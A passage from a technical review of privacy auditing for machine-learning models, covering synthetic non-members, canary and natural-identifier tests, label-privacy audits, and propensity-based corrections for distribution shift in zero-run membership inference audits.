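Cebere and colleagues then built a better set of artificial images. They used an existing diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, to generate 104,000 candidates across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Birds, cats and dogs had been the hardest to imitate, so they generated twice as many of each as of any other class. They discarded 1,083 images that other classifiers confidently assigned to the wrong class, but kept ambiguous ones because real photographs can be ambiguous too.

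They chose 5,000 images per class from the rest. To do this, they sorted the real images of each class into 250 groups of similar pictures and filled each group with generated images in the same proportion. They also matched the mix of easy and difficult images. They wanted the whole collection to resemble the real one, because picking the most convincing images individually would have made the set too easy.

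This reduced the AUC for telling real images from generated ones to between 0.64 and 0.68. That is still too high for an uncorrected audit, but low enough that the researchers could obtain positive lower bounds on leakage after correcting for the remaining difference.

Most auditors would struggle to repeat this. CIFAR-10 is one of the most studied image collections, and good generators for it already exist. The selection also used 45,000 of the target's training images as a guide. A hospital would have to build its generator from scratch and would have far fewer records to compare it with.

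The results for text were more confusing. Cebere and colleagues followed PANORAMIA's recipe, in which a fine-tuned GPT-2 reads 64 tokens of a real Wikipedia passage and writes the next 64. Classifiers that used general-purpose text features separated these continuations from real text with an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.68. Yet Kazmi and colleagues had used their baseline to show that c was at least 3.62 for text, which means that at least 97% of the baseline's most confident guesses were right. A moderate AUC doesn't show that c is small, because a minority of real passages may be easy to recognise even if the rest are not. The general-purpose features may also have missed differences that a GPT-2 classifier could detect.

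### Flaws that hide a leak

Flaws in the generator can also make a target look safer than it is. A generator may reproduce some of its training records, which were also in the target's training data. The target will have a low loss on these copies, so the supposed non-members will look like members and the leak will be harder to see. Kazmi and colleagues made their text generator choose next words more randomly, partly to keep its output from resembling its training data too closely. Cebere and colleagues checked that none of their generated passages exactly matched a passage in the target's data, although this would not catch a close paraphrase.

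*Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) found that many membership inference attacks on language models unintentionally detect machine-written text and give it high membership scores, presumably because one language model can easily predict another's writing. If an auditor used a simple loss threshold with generated non-members, the threshold would flag many of them, and the measured false positive rate would be too high, which can hide leakage. An attack trained on generated records, like PANORAMIA's, can learn the same pattern but use it in reverse, treating unusually predictable text as fake, which can exaggerate leakage. The paper concludes that generated text is not a reliable substitute for real non-members.

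The reliability of an audit can depend on how the text is generated. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) addresses a related question, whether a developer trained a model on a whole collection of texts. Its method generates new endings for texts from the collection, then corrects for the remaining differences between real and generated text. Simpler ways of generating text, such as prompting a language model to paraphrase the originals, gave unreliable results even with the correction.

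### Records that belong together

A generator that imitated single records perfectly could still fail, because real records are often connected. Cebere and colleagues give the example of the Enron emails, where the same names and addresses appear in many messages and replies quote the messages they answer. A generator that writes each email separately won't produce convincing threads, even if each email is convincing on its own. A classifier could use the missing connections to tell real emails from artificial ones.

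The connections also affect the target's loss. If the hospital trained its model on four of a patient's five stays, the model will probably do fairly well on the fifth too. That fifth stay is the right comparison for measuring the effect of training on a single stay. An artificial stay belongs to a patient who doesn't exist, so the model has learned nothing about that patient and will tend to have a higher loss on the stay. The attack would then count the whole difference in loss as the effect of training on one stay, when part of it comes from training on the patient's other stays.

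PANORAMIA's proof assumes that records are independent draws from one population, so it does not cover datasets with related records. Kazmi and colleagues recognized this problem in their Wikipedia data, where many passages came from the same article, and tried to limit it by using only the first 50 passages from each article. Cebere and colleagues consider it an open problem to generate whole datasets with realistic connections between records, and think this may be harder than generating realistic individual records.

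## Using randomness already present in the training data

A generator that imitates whole patients may get some of them wrong, but an auditor can avoid this problem if part of each record came from a known random process. Suppose the hospital's software gives every discharge note a random nine-digit reference number, and the hospital later fine-tunes a language model on all its notes. The auditor can copy a note and replace its number with a fresh random one. The copy is a true non-member from the same distribution, because the software was just as likely to have produced the new number. If the model consistently gives the real numbers higher probabilities than the fresh ones, it must have learned them from the data.

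Cebere and colleagues point out that one-run bounds apply directly when members and non-members have the same distribution, even if nobody randomised membership before training. Here, the software's random draw replaces the auditor's random assignment of membership.

### Random secrets inserted before training

The idea grew out of experiments in which researchers inserted the random numbers themselves. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on it. They computed the probability the model assigned to the same sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The inserted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the next most probable number, 281265117, which differs by one digit.

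They summarised the ranking as the secret's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real secret).

A secret that ranks first among a billion has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. One in 1,024 random numbers would reach an exposure of 10 by chance, so a test that flags secrets with an exposure of at least 10 has a false positive rate of about 0.1%. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) uses this connection to relate exposure to membership inference and ε.

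Researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned language models, where it can detect slight memorisation of codes that the model never outputs. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) discusses it for models that predict people's movements.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets already in the data. They trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees and measured the exposure of ten credit card and social security numbers, three of which they could extract from the models. Such numbers are only partly random, though. A credit card number begins with digits that identify the issuer and ends with a check digit, so a fair comparison needs alternatives that follow the same rules.

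Hashes are closer to random. A hash is a fixed-length string that a program computes from a file, often to check whether the file has changed. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested hashes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, on BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. They compared the model's loss on each real hash with its loss on random strings of the same length. They needed about 90 copies of a hash to detect it reliably, although they clearly detected one long hash that occurred only 12 times.

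### Natural identifiers

In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a method for auditing finished models. A natural identifier is a random string that someone published for an ordinary reason, such as a hash, a cryptocurrency address or a version number in a Java program. They found 30,637 identifiers in the Pile and 23,571 in Dolma, another public collection of training text.

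The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor searches known training text for strings with the right length and characters.
2. The auditor removes duplicates and strings that don't look random, such as those containing "0123456789".
3. For each remaining string, the auditor generates alternatives in the same format, including the same pattern of capital letters.
4. The auditor puts each alternative into the original surrounding text and computes its membership score.
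5. The auditor ranks the real string among its alternatives.

The search took about a week on a server with 128 processor cores, but an auditor can search a sample instead. Training Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model once takes about 72,300 GPU-hours.

### From a rank to a bound on epsilon

If the model leaks nothing, the real string is equally likely to have any rank. Among 1,000 candidates, it ranks first with probability 1/1,000. With 100 such strings, the auditor should expect 0.1 first places on average and would see three or more only about 0.015% of the time.

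To get a bound, suppose the training code is ε-differentially private with δ = 0. Before seeing the model, the auditor considers all c candidates equally likely. The model can make the real string at most e^ε times as likely as any alternative, so the auditor's top choice is right with probability at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε).

With two candidates, this is the limit from the one-run audit. With 1,000, it is 0.1% for ε = 0, 0.27% for ε = 1 and 13% for ε = 5. If p is the lowest plausible probability of a first place, then

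ε ≥ ln((c − 1) · p / (1 − p)).

Suppose 10 of the 100 strings rank first. With 95% confidence, p is at least 5.5%, so ε is at least about 4.1.

Adding candidates takes almost no extra work and increases the largest lower bound on ε that the audit can prove. If the auditor compares each of 100 strings with one alternative and is right every time, the bound is 3.5. With 999 alternatives for each string, the same perfect score gives a bound of 10.4.

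When δ is above zero, the number of candidates an audit can use is limited. The full theorem of Rossi and colleagues adds at least c times δ to the chance of error, where c is the number of candidates. With their δ of 0.0001, 1,000 candidates would bring the chance of error to at least 10%, so a 95% bound would be impossible. They used at most 32 candidates in their privacy audits.

### Results on fine-tuned models

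Rossi and colleagues cited a lack of open language models pretrained with differential privacy, so they fine-tuned their own. They trained Pythia models with DP-SGD for 20 epochs on 197 identifiers from the Pile's GitHub test set. The table shows the average lower bounds on ε for the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Proven ε | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
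| 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| No protection | 0.98 | 2.33 | 3.78 |

The extra candidates probably help because the model memorises some strings much better than others. Suppose it memorises a fifth of the 197 strings perfectly and learns nothing about the rest. With two candidates, the auditor is right 60% of the time, and the bound is about 0.15. With 32, the real string ranks first about 22% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, and the bound is about 1.9.

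These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers tried two membership scores and reported the better result. The conditions were also very favourable, because identifiers made up the whole fine-tuning set and the model was trained on each one 20 times. In pretraining, an identifier might appear once among trillions of tokens. The bounds, like UniAud's, apply to replacing one record with another rather than adding or removing one.

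### Testing whether a developer used a whole dataset

Suppose the hospital suspects that a company trained a language model on a stolen copy of its notes. It needs to know only whether the company used the collection, not which notes the model remembers. Dataset inference addresses this question by combining weak evidence from many records into one statistical test. The test normally requires a private held-out set from the same source, which the hospital wouldn't have if the thief took everything. Random reference numbers would solve this problem, because the hospital can generate as many new ones as it likes.

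Rossi and colleagues tested this on Pythia models trained on the Pile and on OLMo, which was trained on Dolma. For each collection of text, they took 100 identifiers and generated 127 alternatives to each. They trained a classifier to combine several membership scores, tested it only on identifiers excluded from its training, and used its output to rank each real identifier against its alternatives. If the model was not trained on the collection, the ranks should be spread evenly. They set a threshold of 0.01 for the p-value, which is the probability of ranks at least this uneven arising by chance.

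All 31 tests on training data passed, with p-values of 0.0031 or less. None of the seven tests on held-out data passed, and their lowest p-value was 0.066. Seven tests are too few to establish a low false positive rate by themselves, so the main reason to trust the method is that the identifiers are random.

The method's success is harder to explain. On the GitHub data, the plain loss separated real identifiers from generated ones with an AUC of 0.72 for the largest Pythia model. For OLMo, no single score had an AUC above 0.52 on any collection, yet the test still gave p-values of 0.0003 or less. The classifier must have found patterns in the combined scores that no single score showed. These patterns might come from memorisation or from a remaining difference between real and generated strings. A matched held-out set from each collection could help settle the question, but the researchers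 had one for only a few collections.

The method was also much faster than dataset inference with generated text. On the GitHub data, it took 34 minutes instead of 35 hours and gave a far smaller p-value.

### Strings that are not random enough

An inaccurate generator can produce very strong evidence of a leak that doesn't exist. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately swapped upper and lower case in the generated strings, dataset inference gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴ for identifiers the model had never trained on. Making the strings one character too long or too short distorted the result much less.

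*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) states that the false positive rate is known only if the real string was drawn uniformly at random and independently of the model. Many identifiers are only partly random. In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), researchers planted network addresses in training data and compared each with 100 valid variants that shared its fixed part, such as the network prefix. Otherwise, a model that had learned only the common prefix would appear to have memorised the whole address.

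Rossi and colleagues use a blind classifier to rank each string against its alternatives, and they discard strings that rank too high or too low. This removes many false identifiers, but it may also make the remaining real strings slightly more typical than the generated ones, which don't go through the same filter.

Duplicates cause a different problem, because a model may have memorised a string from somewhere other than the dataset under suspicion. For example, the hash of an empty file is always the same, and Wei and colleagues note that it appears in many error messages and programs. Removing duplicates from one collection doesn't rule out copies in another. Duplicates can also make a bound on ε false, just as a single coin flip for many canaries would, because replacing a string that appears in 50 records changes all 50.

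Rossi and colleagues extended the idea to school mathematics problems by replacing the numbers and recalculating the answers. For example, a problem about 48 hair clips became one about 46. Dataset inference gave a p-value of about 0.000002 for a model fine-tuned on 100 such problems. But the people who wrote the problems didn't choose their numbers by a known random process. They may have preferred numbers that are easy to work with, and a model could learn that preference without memorising any problem.

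### Swapping labels instead of strings

A record's label is the answer the model learns to predict. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that labels are partly unpredictable. Suppose the hospital trains a model to predict whether patients will be readmitted within a month. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, so an auditor can keep a patient's record unchanged and draw another plausible outcome.

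The developer first trains the target model on all the real labels, without changing anything for the audit. The auditor then needs a second model that has not trained on these patients, such as a model trained on other data from the same source or an earlier checkpoint of the target. If the second model gives a patient a 30% chance of readmission, the auditor draws "readmitted" as the substitute label with probability 30%. The auditor then flips a coin to choose whether to show the attacker the real label or the substitute, and the attacker guesses which it is or abstains.

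The attacker's score starts with the difference between the two models' probabilities for the label. If the target gives the label "readmitted" 90% and the second model gives it 30%, the difference is 0.6, which suggests that the target trained on that label. The attacker then multiplies the difference by the square of one minus the second model's probability, here 0.7², for a score of 0.29. This gives less weight to predictable patients, whose real and substitute labels will usually be the same.

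The audit tests a form of label differential privacy. This guarantee requires the trained model to be hard to distinguish from one produced by a simulator that sees everything except one patient's label, which it fills in with a random draw. As in standard differential privacy, ε and δ limit how distinguishable the two models can be. The auditor uses the number of correct guesses to compute a lower bound on ε.

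The substitute labels must also follow nearly the same distribution as the real ones. The theorem allows a difference of up to τ (tau) between the two distributions for each patient, but the auditor has to know τ. In simulations by Kalemaj and colleagues, allowing for a τ of 0.01 reduced the bound to almost zero. They recommend setting τ to zero if the second model is the best available, because an attacker with similar resources presumably couldn't do better.

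That assumption is doubtful when the second model is an old checkpoint. Suppose a new treatment has reduced readmissions. The target has learned this from thousands of patients, but the checkpoint hasn't, so its substitute labels include too many readmissions. The target can help identify these substitute labels even if it hasn't memorised anyone's outcome, and the audit will report this as leakage.

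For CIFAR-10, Kalemaj and colleagues treated the image classes as private labels and tested four training methods. The bounds were between 0.4 and 0.9 at a proven ε of 1, and between 1.9 and 2.2 at a proven ε of 10. Without protection, they were between 2.1 and 2.5. On Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks, the bounds were about 0.06 at a proven ε of 0.1 and between 0.3 and 0.6 at a proven ε of 1. These results were close to those of a membership attack that compared the same two models.

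None of these bounds exceeded the proven ε, which is some evidence that the substitute labels were good enough. The most useful check is a CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 1 and a bound of 0.79, because it was still 91% accurate, almost as accurate as the unprotected models. However, the two most accurate models at that ε had the two highest bounds, which could mean that the audit counted some ordinary learning as leakage. The researchers also reported the best result from 100 different numbers of guesses, although fixing the number in advance lowered the CIFAR-10 bounds only slightly.

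The audit left the target's training data unchanged, but it needed a second model as a reference. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, that model trained on half of the images, so the target couldn't use them. A developer who has saved an earlier checkpoint and is auditing newer data can use the checkpoint instead, which avoids training a reference model and reserving data for it.

### What these audits can miss

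Label privacy is a weaker protection than membership privacy because it treats the rest of the record as public. A dementia clinic's model could keep every patient's outcome private and still reveal who attended the clinic. A low label bound is therefore little evidence about membership leakage. A high one is more informative because swapping a label can at most double the ε for adding or removing a whole record. A valid label bound of 2 thus implies an ε of at least 1 for whole records, ignoring δ.

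Random strings have a similar limitation, because a model may memorise a note's reference number but not the diagnosis, or the reverse. Carlini and colleagues recommend secrets unlike the rest of the data for estimating worst-case leakage and more typical ones for estimating average leakage. Rossi and colleagues compared several kinds of text by fine-tuning a model on 100 examples of each and running dataset inference. Identifiers from GitHub gave stronger evidence than ordinary text, but random strings of 32 hexadecimal characters, the format of a common type of hash, gave much weaker evidence. An audit based on identifiers can therefore overstate or understate how much a model leaks about ordinary prose.

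Many datasets can't support such an audit. The hospital's original discharge model, which predicts a date from clinical measurements, isn't given reference numbers and so can't leak them. Photographs usually contain no random strings either. Even in text, identifiers are concentrated in a few sources. GitHub and StackExchange supplied three-quarters of those in the Pile, while Rossi and colleagues found only 15 in its collection of court opinions and four in the Enron emails.

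## Correcting for non-members that differ from the training data

When the data contain no usable randomness and the developer kept nothing back, an auditor may have to use non-members that visibly differ from the members. In a thought experiment by Cebere and colleagues, a model ignores its training data and always gives the same output, so it leaks nothing and its ε is 0. The members are books published before 2020, and the non-members are books published after 2023. Vocabulary and topics alone distinguish the two groups, so an attack that uses their text will do much better than chance. An auditor who doesn't correct for this difference will wrongly conclude that the model leaks.

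In a zero-run audit, the members and non-members are fixed and the auditor has no control over training. The audit can correct for differences between the two groups by estimating how much of an attack's success those differences alone could explain and attributing only the rest to the model.

Such an audit would suit the hospital that trained its discharge model on every patient it had, because patients who arrived after training can serve as non-members. Suppose the training data end in 2024 and the auditor uses patients first admitted in 2026. The hospital doesn't have to hold back any training data, but the later patients differ from those the model trained on. For example, the unusual infection may be only a quarter as common among them.

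### A trial without random assignment

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a drug, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average. In an observational study, doctors chose whom to treat, and the treated patients may have been sicker to begin with. Sickness is then a confounder, because it affects both who gets treated and the outcome.

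*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to privacy tests. The treatment is including a record in the training data, and the outcome is the record's membership score. An audit that retrains the model for each random choice to include or exclude a record is a randomised trial. A one-run audit is a trial with interference, meaning that treating one subject affects others, as when vaccinating one person protects the neighbours. A zero-run audit is an observational study with the same interference, and its confounder is whatever distinguishes the members' records from the non-members'.

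Statisticians adjust observational studies with a propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics received the treatment. In an audit, it is the probability that a record is a member, judged from the record alone:

π(x) = Pr(member | record x).

A record's propensity depends on how many members and non-members the auditor collects. Suppose the numbers are equal. Without distribution shift, every record has a propensity of 0.5. If an infection is four times as common among the training patients as among the later patients used as non-members, four in five infection patients in the audit are members, so their propensity is 0.8. If hernias are equally common in both groups, hernia patients still have a propensity of 0.5.

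The auditor estimates propensities by training a classifier to tell members from non-members without using the target model. Earlier sections used this blind classifier only as a warning, but here its output is part of the audit. The method also needs overlap, meaning that few records have propensities near 0 or 1. If only the later patients could have received a new drug, every record that mentions it has a propensity of 0, and there are no members to compare with those patients.

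### Separating the record's evidence from the model's

Suppose the auditor sees a record x and the trained model θ. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is a member are the odds from the record alone, multiplied by how much more likely training was to produce this model with x than without it. In logarithms,

ln [Pr(member | x, θ) / Pr(non-member | x, θ)] = ln [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] + ln [p(θ | x, member) / p(θ | x, non-member)].

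The first term on the right is the record's contribution. The second is the model's, and if the training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, it must lie between −ε and ε. Let ε_DS(x) be the size of the first term, ignoring its sign. A guess about x is then right with probability at most

e^(ε + ε_DS(x)) / (1 + e^(ε + ε_DS(x))).

When every propensity is 0.5, ε_DS is zero and this limit is the same as the one-run audit's. For the infection patient, ε_DS is ln 4, or 1.39. If the training has an ε of 1, the odds of a correct guess about such a patient can reach 4 × e, or 10.9 to 1, which is an accuracy of 92%. An auditor who ignored the shift would conclude from that accuracy that ε is 2.4.

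### One penalty for all records

The simpler of the two corrections subtracts the largest ε_DS in the audit from the uncorrected bound. It treats record selection and training as two successive leaky processes, whose ε values add up. If all propensities lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty is 1.39, so the uncorrected bound of 2.4 falls to 1.0. The method can also tolerate a small share of records outside this range by allowing for a larger chance of error. PANORAMIA's c is the same kind of penalty without that tolerance.

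On the scale of Gaussian differential privacy, the two sources combine as

μ_total² = μ² + μ_DS².

The range from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a μ_DS of 1.68. If the audit shows that μ_total is at least 2, the model's own μ is at least about 1.1.

This global correction is valid but often larger than necessary, because the most recognisable records determine the penalty for every record. A few infection patients would raise the hospital's penalty to 1.39 even if all its other patients had propensities of 0.5.

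### Discarding guesses that were easy anyway

The second correction adjusts each guess separately. A correct guess about a record with a propensity of 0.99 says almost nothing about the model, so the auditor usually throws it away. To test whether a particular ε is possible, the auditor keeps each guess with probability

b(x) = (1 + e^(−ε − ε_DS(x))) / (1 + e^(−ε)).

A discarded guess still counts towards the total number of guesses, but not as a correct one. Multiplying b(x) by the earlier limit on accuracy gives e^ε / (1 + e^ε), so the auditor can use the same binomial test as in a one-run audit. For instance, someone who never sees the model can guess correctly for 80% of infection patients. At ε = 0, the auditor keeps 62.5% of those guesses, so 80% × 62.5% = 50% count as correct, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing.

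Suppose the attack makes 180 guesses about patients with a propensity of 0.5 and 20 about infection patients, and gets 90% right in each group. Without correction, 180 correct guesses out of 200 give a bound on ε of 1.8. The global correction reduces the bound to 0.4. When testing an ε of 1.7 with the pointwise correction, the auditor keeps all the correct guesses about the first group and about 88% of the correct guesses about infection patients. That leaves about 178 correct guesses out of 200, which gives a bound of about 1.7.

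The version for f-differential privacy, which Cebere and colleagues use in their experiments, discards more. It has to work for any trade-off curve, and its probability of keeping a guess doesn't depend on ε:

b(x) = e^(−ε_DS(x)).

| Propensity | Kept when testing ε = 0 | Kept when testing ε = 2 | Kept in the f-privacy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 91% | 25% |
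| 0.99 | 50.5% | 88% | 1% |

The sum of these probabilities over all the records is the audit's effective sample size. Reporting it shows how much evidence was lost to the shift. The auditor can also adapt the attack to the correction by ranking its guesses by confidence multiplied by b(x), which favors records whose membership is hard to tell without the model.

### Results on models with and without a known answer

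Cebere and colleagues first tested their corrections on a program that publishes the sum of its records plus Gaussian noise and has a true μ of 2/3. They kept the memberships, the noise and the program's output fixed, and varied only an extra feature of the records that was correlated with membership. As this feature became more revealing, the uncorrected bound rose above 2/3, which a valid bound cannot do. Both corrected bounds stayed below 2/3. The global one quickly lost power, while the pointwise one remained informative under moderate shifts but weakened under the strongest.

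They then audited image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The non-members were the carefully selected artificial images described earlier. The attack combined the target's loss on each image with the image's estimated propensity. The table gives the range of lower bounds from four propensity classifiers.

| Training method | Parameters trained | Lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, new linear final layer | 20,500 | 0.03–0.08 |
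| Pretrained network, larger new final section | 16.8 million | 0.59–0.65 |
| Pretrained network, all layers retrained | 66.9 million | 0.43–0.51 |
| All layers trained from scratch | 66.9 million | 0.58–0.62 |

The linear layer gave much smaller lower bounds on leakage than the other methods, and the choice of classifier made little difference. The ranking of the other three methods is harder to interpret, because a method with a smaller lower bound may still leak more.

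The text experiments used GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages, with non-members generated by PANORAMIA's method. The correction retained the equivalent of 60% to 70% of the sample.

| Training epochs | Corrected lower bound on μ, six classifiers | Uncorrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.172–0.211 | 0.725 |
| 75 | 0.498–0.577 | 1.399 |
| 150 | 0.670–0.758 | 1.856 |

Even the most conservative corrected bounds rose from 0.172 to 0.670, and the model's predictions on unseen text got worse over the same period, as they would if it were memorising. The audit used the same kind of records at every stage, so a fixed flaw in the generated text probably doesn't explain the rise. The uncorrected figures also rose, but they are 2.5 to 4 times as high and aren't valid bounds.

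### When the two groups barely overlap

The correction reduces the bound to zero for the pairing of Enron emails with spam mentioned earlier. The pairing comes from a study of how much text the Pythia models would reproduce, which used the TREC spam collection as a comparison. Classifiers told the two collections apart with AUCs close to 0.98, so most guesses are easy without the model and the correction discards nearly all of them. The zero bound doesn't show that the models kept the Enron emails private, because the audit would probably have returned zero whether or not they did.

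Cebere and colleagues prove that no method can correct an audit if the members and non-members don't overlap at all. Their argument compares two programs. In the hospital example, the first would flag every patient admitted before 2025, regardless of its training data, so its ε is 0. The second would flag the same patients and also anyone in its training data. It has no finite ε, because training it on a single 2026 patient would make it flag that patient.

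If all the training patients were admitted before 2025, both programs produce the same model. An audit that rarely flags the first program by mistake must therefore rarely flag the second, even though the second offers no privacy. The auditor could tell them apart only if the training data included a patient admitted in 2025 or later.

### Predicting the missing scores

Discarding guesses loses a lot of evidence when the shift is large. Yang and colleagues instead try to predict the scores that properly matched non-members would have received, a method they call score transport.

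The method assumes that two non-members with similar records have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from. A pretrained model unrelated to the target summarises each record as a list of numbers. The auditor then trains a small network on the later patients to predict the target's score from this summary, and applies the network to the training patients' records. The auditor can't use the training patients' actual scores here because training may have raised them.

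One version, residual transport, adds a later patient's prediction error to the network's prediction for a training patient. Suppose a 2026 patient scores 2.0 and the network predicted 1.5, an error of 0.5. If the network predicts 0.8 for a training patient, the transported score is 1.3. The other version, quantile transport, uses quantile regression to keep the later patient's rank. If that patient scores higher than 90% of similar later patients, the transported score is the one that 90% of non-members resembling the training patient should fall below. Repeating either method with many training patients gives the auditor an artificial set of non-member scores to compare with the members' real scores.

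These predictions can be wrong where the training patients resemble few of the later ones. The auditor estimates the damage in five steps:

1. Sort the later patients by how far they lie in the direction of the training patients.
2. Train the score predictor on the least similar slice and apply it to the most similar slice.
3. Run the audit with the predicted scores and again with the true scores, which are known for this slice. The difference is the amount by which prediction inflated the bound.
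4. Repeat this with 50 different slice widths, since narrower slices lie further apart.
5. Fit a line near the top of these errors, read off the error at the real distance between the two groups, and subtract it from the bound.

The table compares the result with an audit that used properly matched non-members. It shows the better version of score transport for each dataset.

| Members and substitute non-members | Bound on μ, matched non-members | Bound on μ, score transport |
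|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images; images with strongly altered brightness | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 images; CINIC-10 images | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Photographs of objects; paintings of the same kinds of object | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Scientific papers from February 2023; papers from February 2026 | 1.49 | 1.39 |

Without correction, the two CIFAR-10 audits gave 1.51 and 2.00. Yang and colleagues also ran both propensity corrections, which became more cautious as the shift grew and often gave bounds near zero. On advertising-click data, a seven-day gap between members and non-members hardly affected the audit. With a 23-day gap, the uncorrected audit clearly overstated the leak, but score transport did not.

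One audit took one to three hours on a single older GPU. It required training about 10,000 small networks to predict scores, but not retraining the target model.

Score transport gets these tighter bounds by making a stronger assumption. It has to predict how the target scores unfamiliar records, whereas the propensity method assumes nothing about those scores. When Yang and colleagues checked their assumption against real matched non-members, it failed on CINIC-10 and on the paintings. The matched non-members scored higher than predicted, an error that exaggerates the gap between members and non-members and so inflates the bound. Without the final subtraction, some transported bounds were higher than those from matched non-members.

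The subtraction is safe only if moving from the later patients to the training patients causes no more error than moving between slices of the later patients. The hospital can't check this because it lacks matched non-members. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the two groups are further apart than any pair of slices. For the paintings, calibrating on only the closer pairs lowered the average bound from 0.28 to as little as 0.06. In a simulation with an extreme shift, neither version gave a useful result.

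The first program from the impossibility proof would defeat this method. It flags only patients admitted before 2025, so all the 2026 patients receive the same low score. The network learns to predict low scores everywhere, and the slices show no error because the prediction is right for every later patient. But the members all have high scores, so the audit reports a large leak from a program that doesn't use its training data. A real model is unlikely to have such a sharp cutoff, though a sudden change in hospital practice could cause a milder version of this error.

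Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the result is unlikely to exceed the bound from an audit with matched non-members. It does not directly compare the result with the model's true μ.

### Reweighting an attack's success rate

An auditor may only want to know how well an attack really works, without deriving a bound on ε or μ. Even and colleagues correct the usual measures, such as AUC and the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, by giving each non-member the weight

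w(x) = π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

Suppose 4% of the training patients had the infection but only 1% of the 2026 patients did. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 80% of the patients with the infection are members, so each non-member with the infection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes up for the infection being a quarter as common in 2026. If a test wrongly flags half of the non-members with the infection and 1% of the other non-members, the raw false positive rate is about 1.5%, but the reweighted rate is about 3%. Using the raw rate in ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR) would overstate the lower bound on ε by about 0.7.

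One test of the correction used a CIFAR-10 classifier, with noise added to 10% of the member images and 90% of the non-member images. The attack's AUC was 0.72 before correction and 0.63 after it, compared with 0.65 for matched non-members. A harder test used a small Pythia model fine-tuned on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, with titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. Reweighting lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result with held-out Biden-era titles.

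They also re-examined an attack on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using six text collections from earlier research. Filtering had made the non-members in these collections unusual. For scientific papers, medical papers and GitHub code, where the non-members differed most from the training data, the correction removed most of the apparent signal.

Reweighting becomes unstable when overlap is poor. A non-member with a propensity of 0.99 has a weight of 99, so a few unusual patients can determine the result. The pointwise audit would discard nearly all guesses about these patients. One alternative, from Even and colleagues, predicts non-member scores from the records, much as score transport does. Their third method combines this prediction with reweighting and gives the right answer in large samples if either the propensities or the predicted scores are right.

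The reweighted measures are estimates for a whole population, so they don't guarantee a lower bound on ε and could hide a high risk to a small group. Their accuracy also depends on stable training, meaning that changing one record has little effect on the model's behavior on the others.

### How far to trust a corrected bound

The propensity corrections give a valid bound if every estimated propensity is either exactly right or further from 0.5 than the true value. Overestimating the shift only weakens the audit, but underestimating it can make the bound false, because evidence of membership that comes from the record itself is then counted as leakage from the model. A poor classifier tends to underestimate the shift, as a weak baseline does in PANORAMIA.

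Cebere and colleagues allow for part of this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw 600 random resamples of the data used to train the classifier, retrain it on each one, recompute the bound and report a value near the bottom of the range. This is valid only in the limit of large samples and under technical conditions that an auditor can't check in practice. It also measures only chance variation in the classifier's results. If the numerical summary of a patient's record omits the ward, and the hospital opened a new ward in 2026, none of the 600 classifiers can use the new ward to recognize later records. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the audit with different summaries as well as different classifiers. The summaries shouldn't come from the target model, because an auditor could then mistake the model's leakage for distribution shift.

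A critic can refute a set of published propensities, though nobody can certify that they are right. Suppose the auditor publishes a propensity of 0.8 for each of 100 infection patients, some of them members and some not. A critic then builds a classifier that, without using the model, correctly labels 95 of the 100 as members or non-members. Applying the pointwise correction at ε = 0 keeps 62.5% of the correct guesses, or about 59. If the published propensities were right or too cautious, 59 or more correct guesses would remain less than 5% of the time, so the critic can reject them. Cebere and colleagues suggest publishing the propensity model and the audit data so that others can try this, although propensities that pass such a test may still be wrong.

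An audit can also overstate a leak if the researchers try several thresholds or numbers of guesses and report the best result. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) recalculated bounds from earlier audits that had done this. The original bounds had exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed, and valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller. They list the zero-run audit among those that don't clearly state how the researchers chose the threshold. Cebere and colleagues do say that they selected the attack's decision rule on separate data and then fixed it, which would avoid the bias if that step also set the number of guesses.

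Yang and colleagues tried four different numbers of guesses and reported the best result. A standard correction for picking the best of four lowered their bounds by at most 16%. But they recommend reporting whichever version of score transport gives the larger bound, and their correction doesn't cover that choice.

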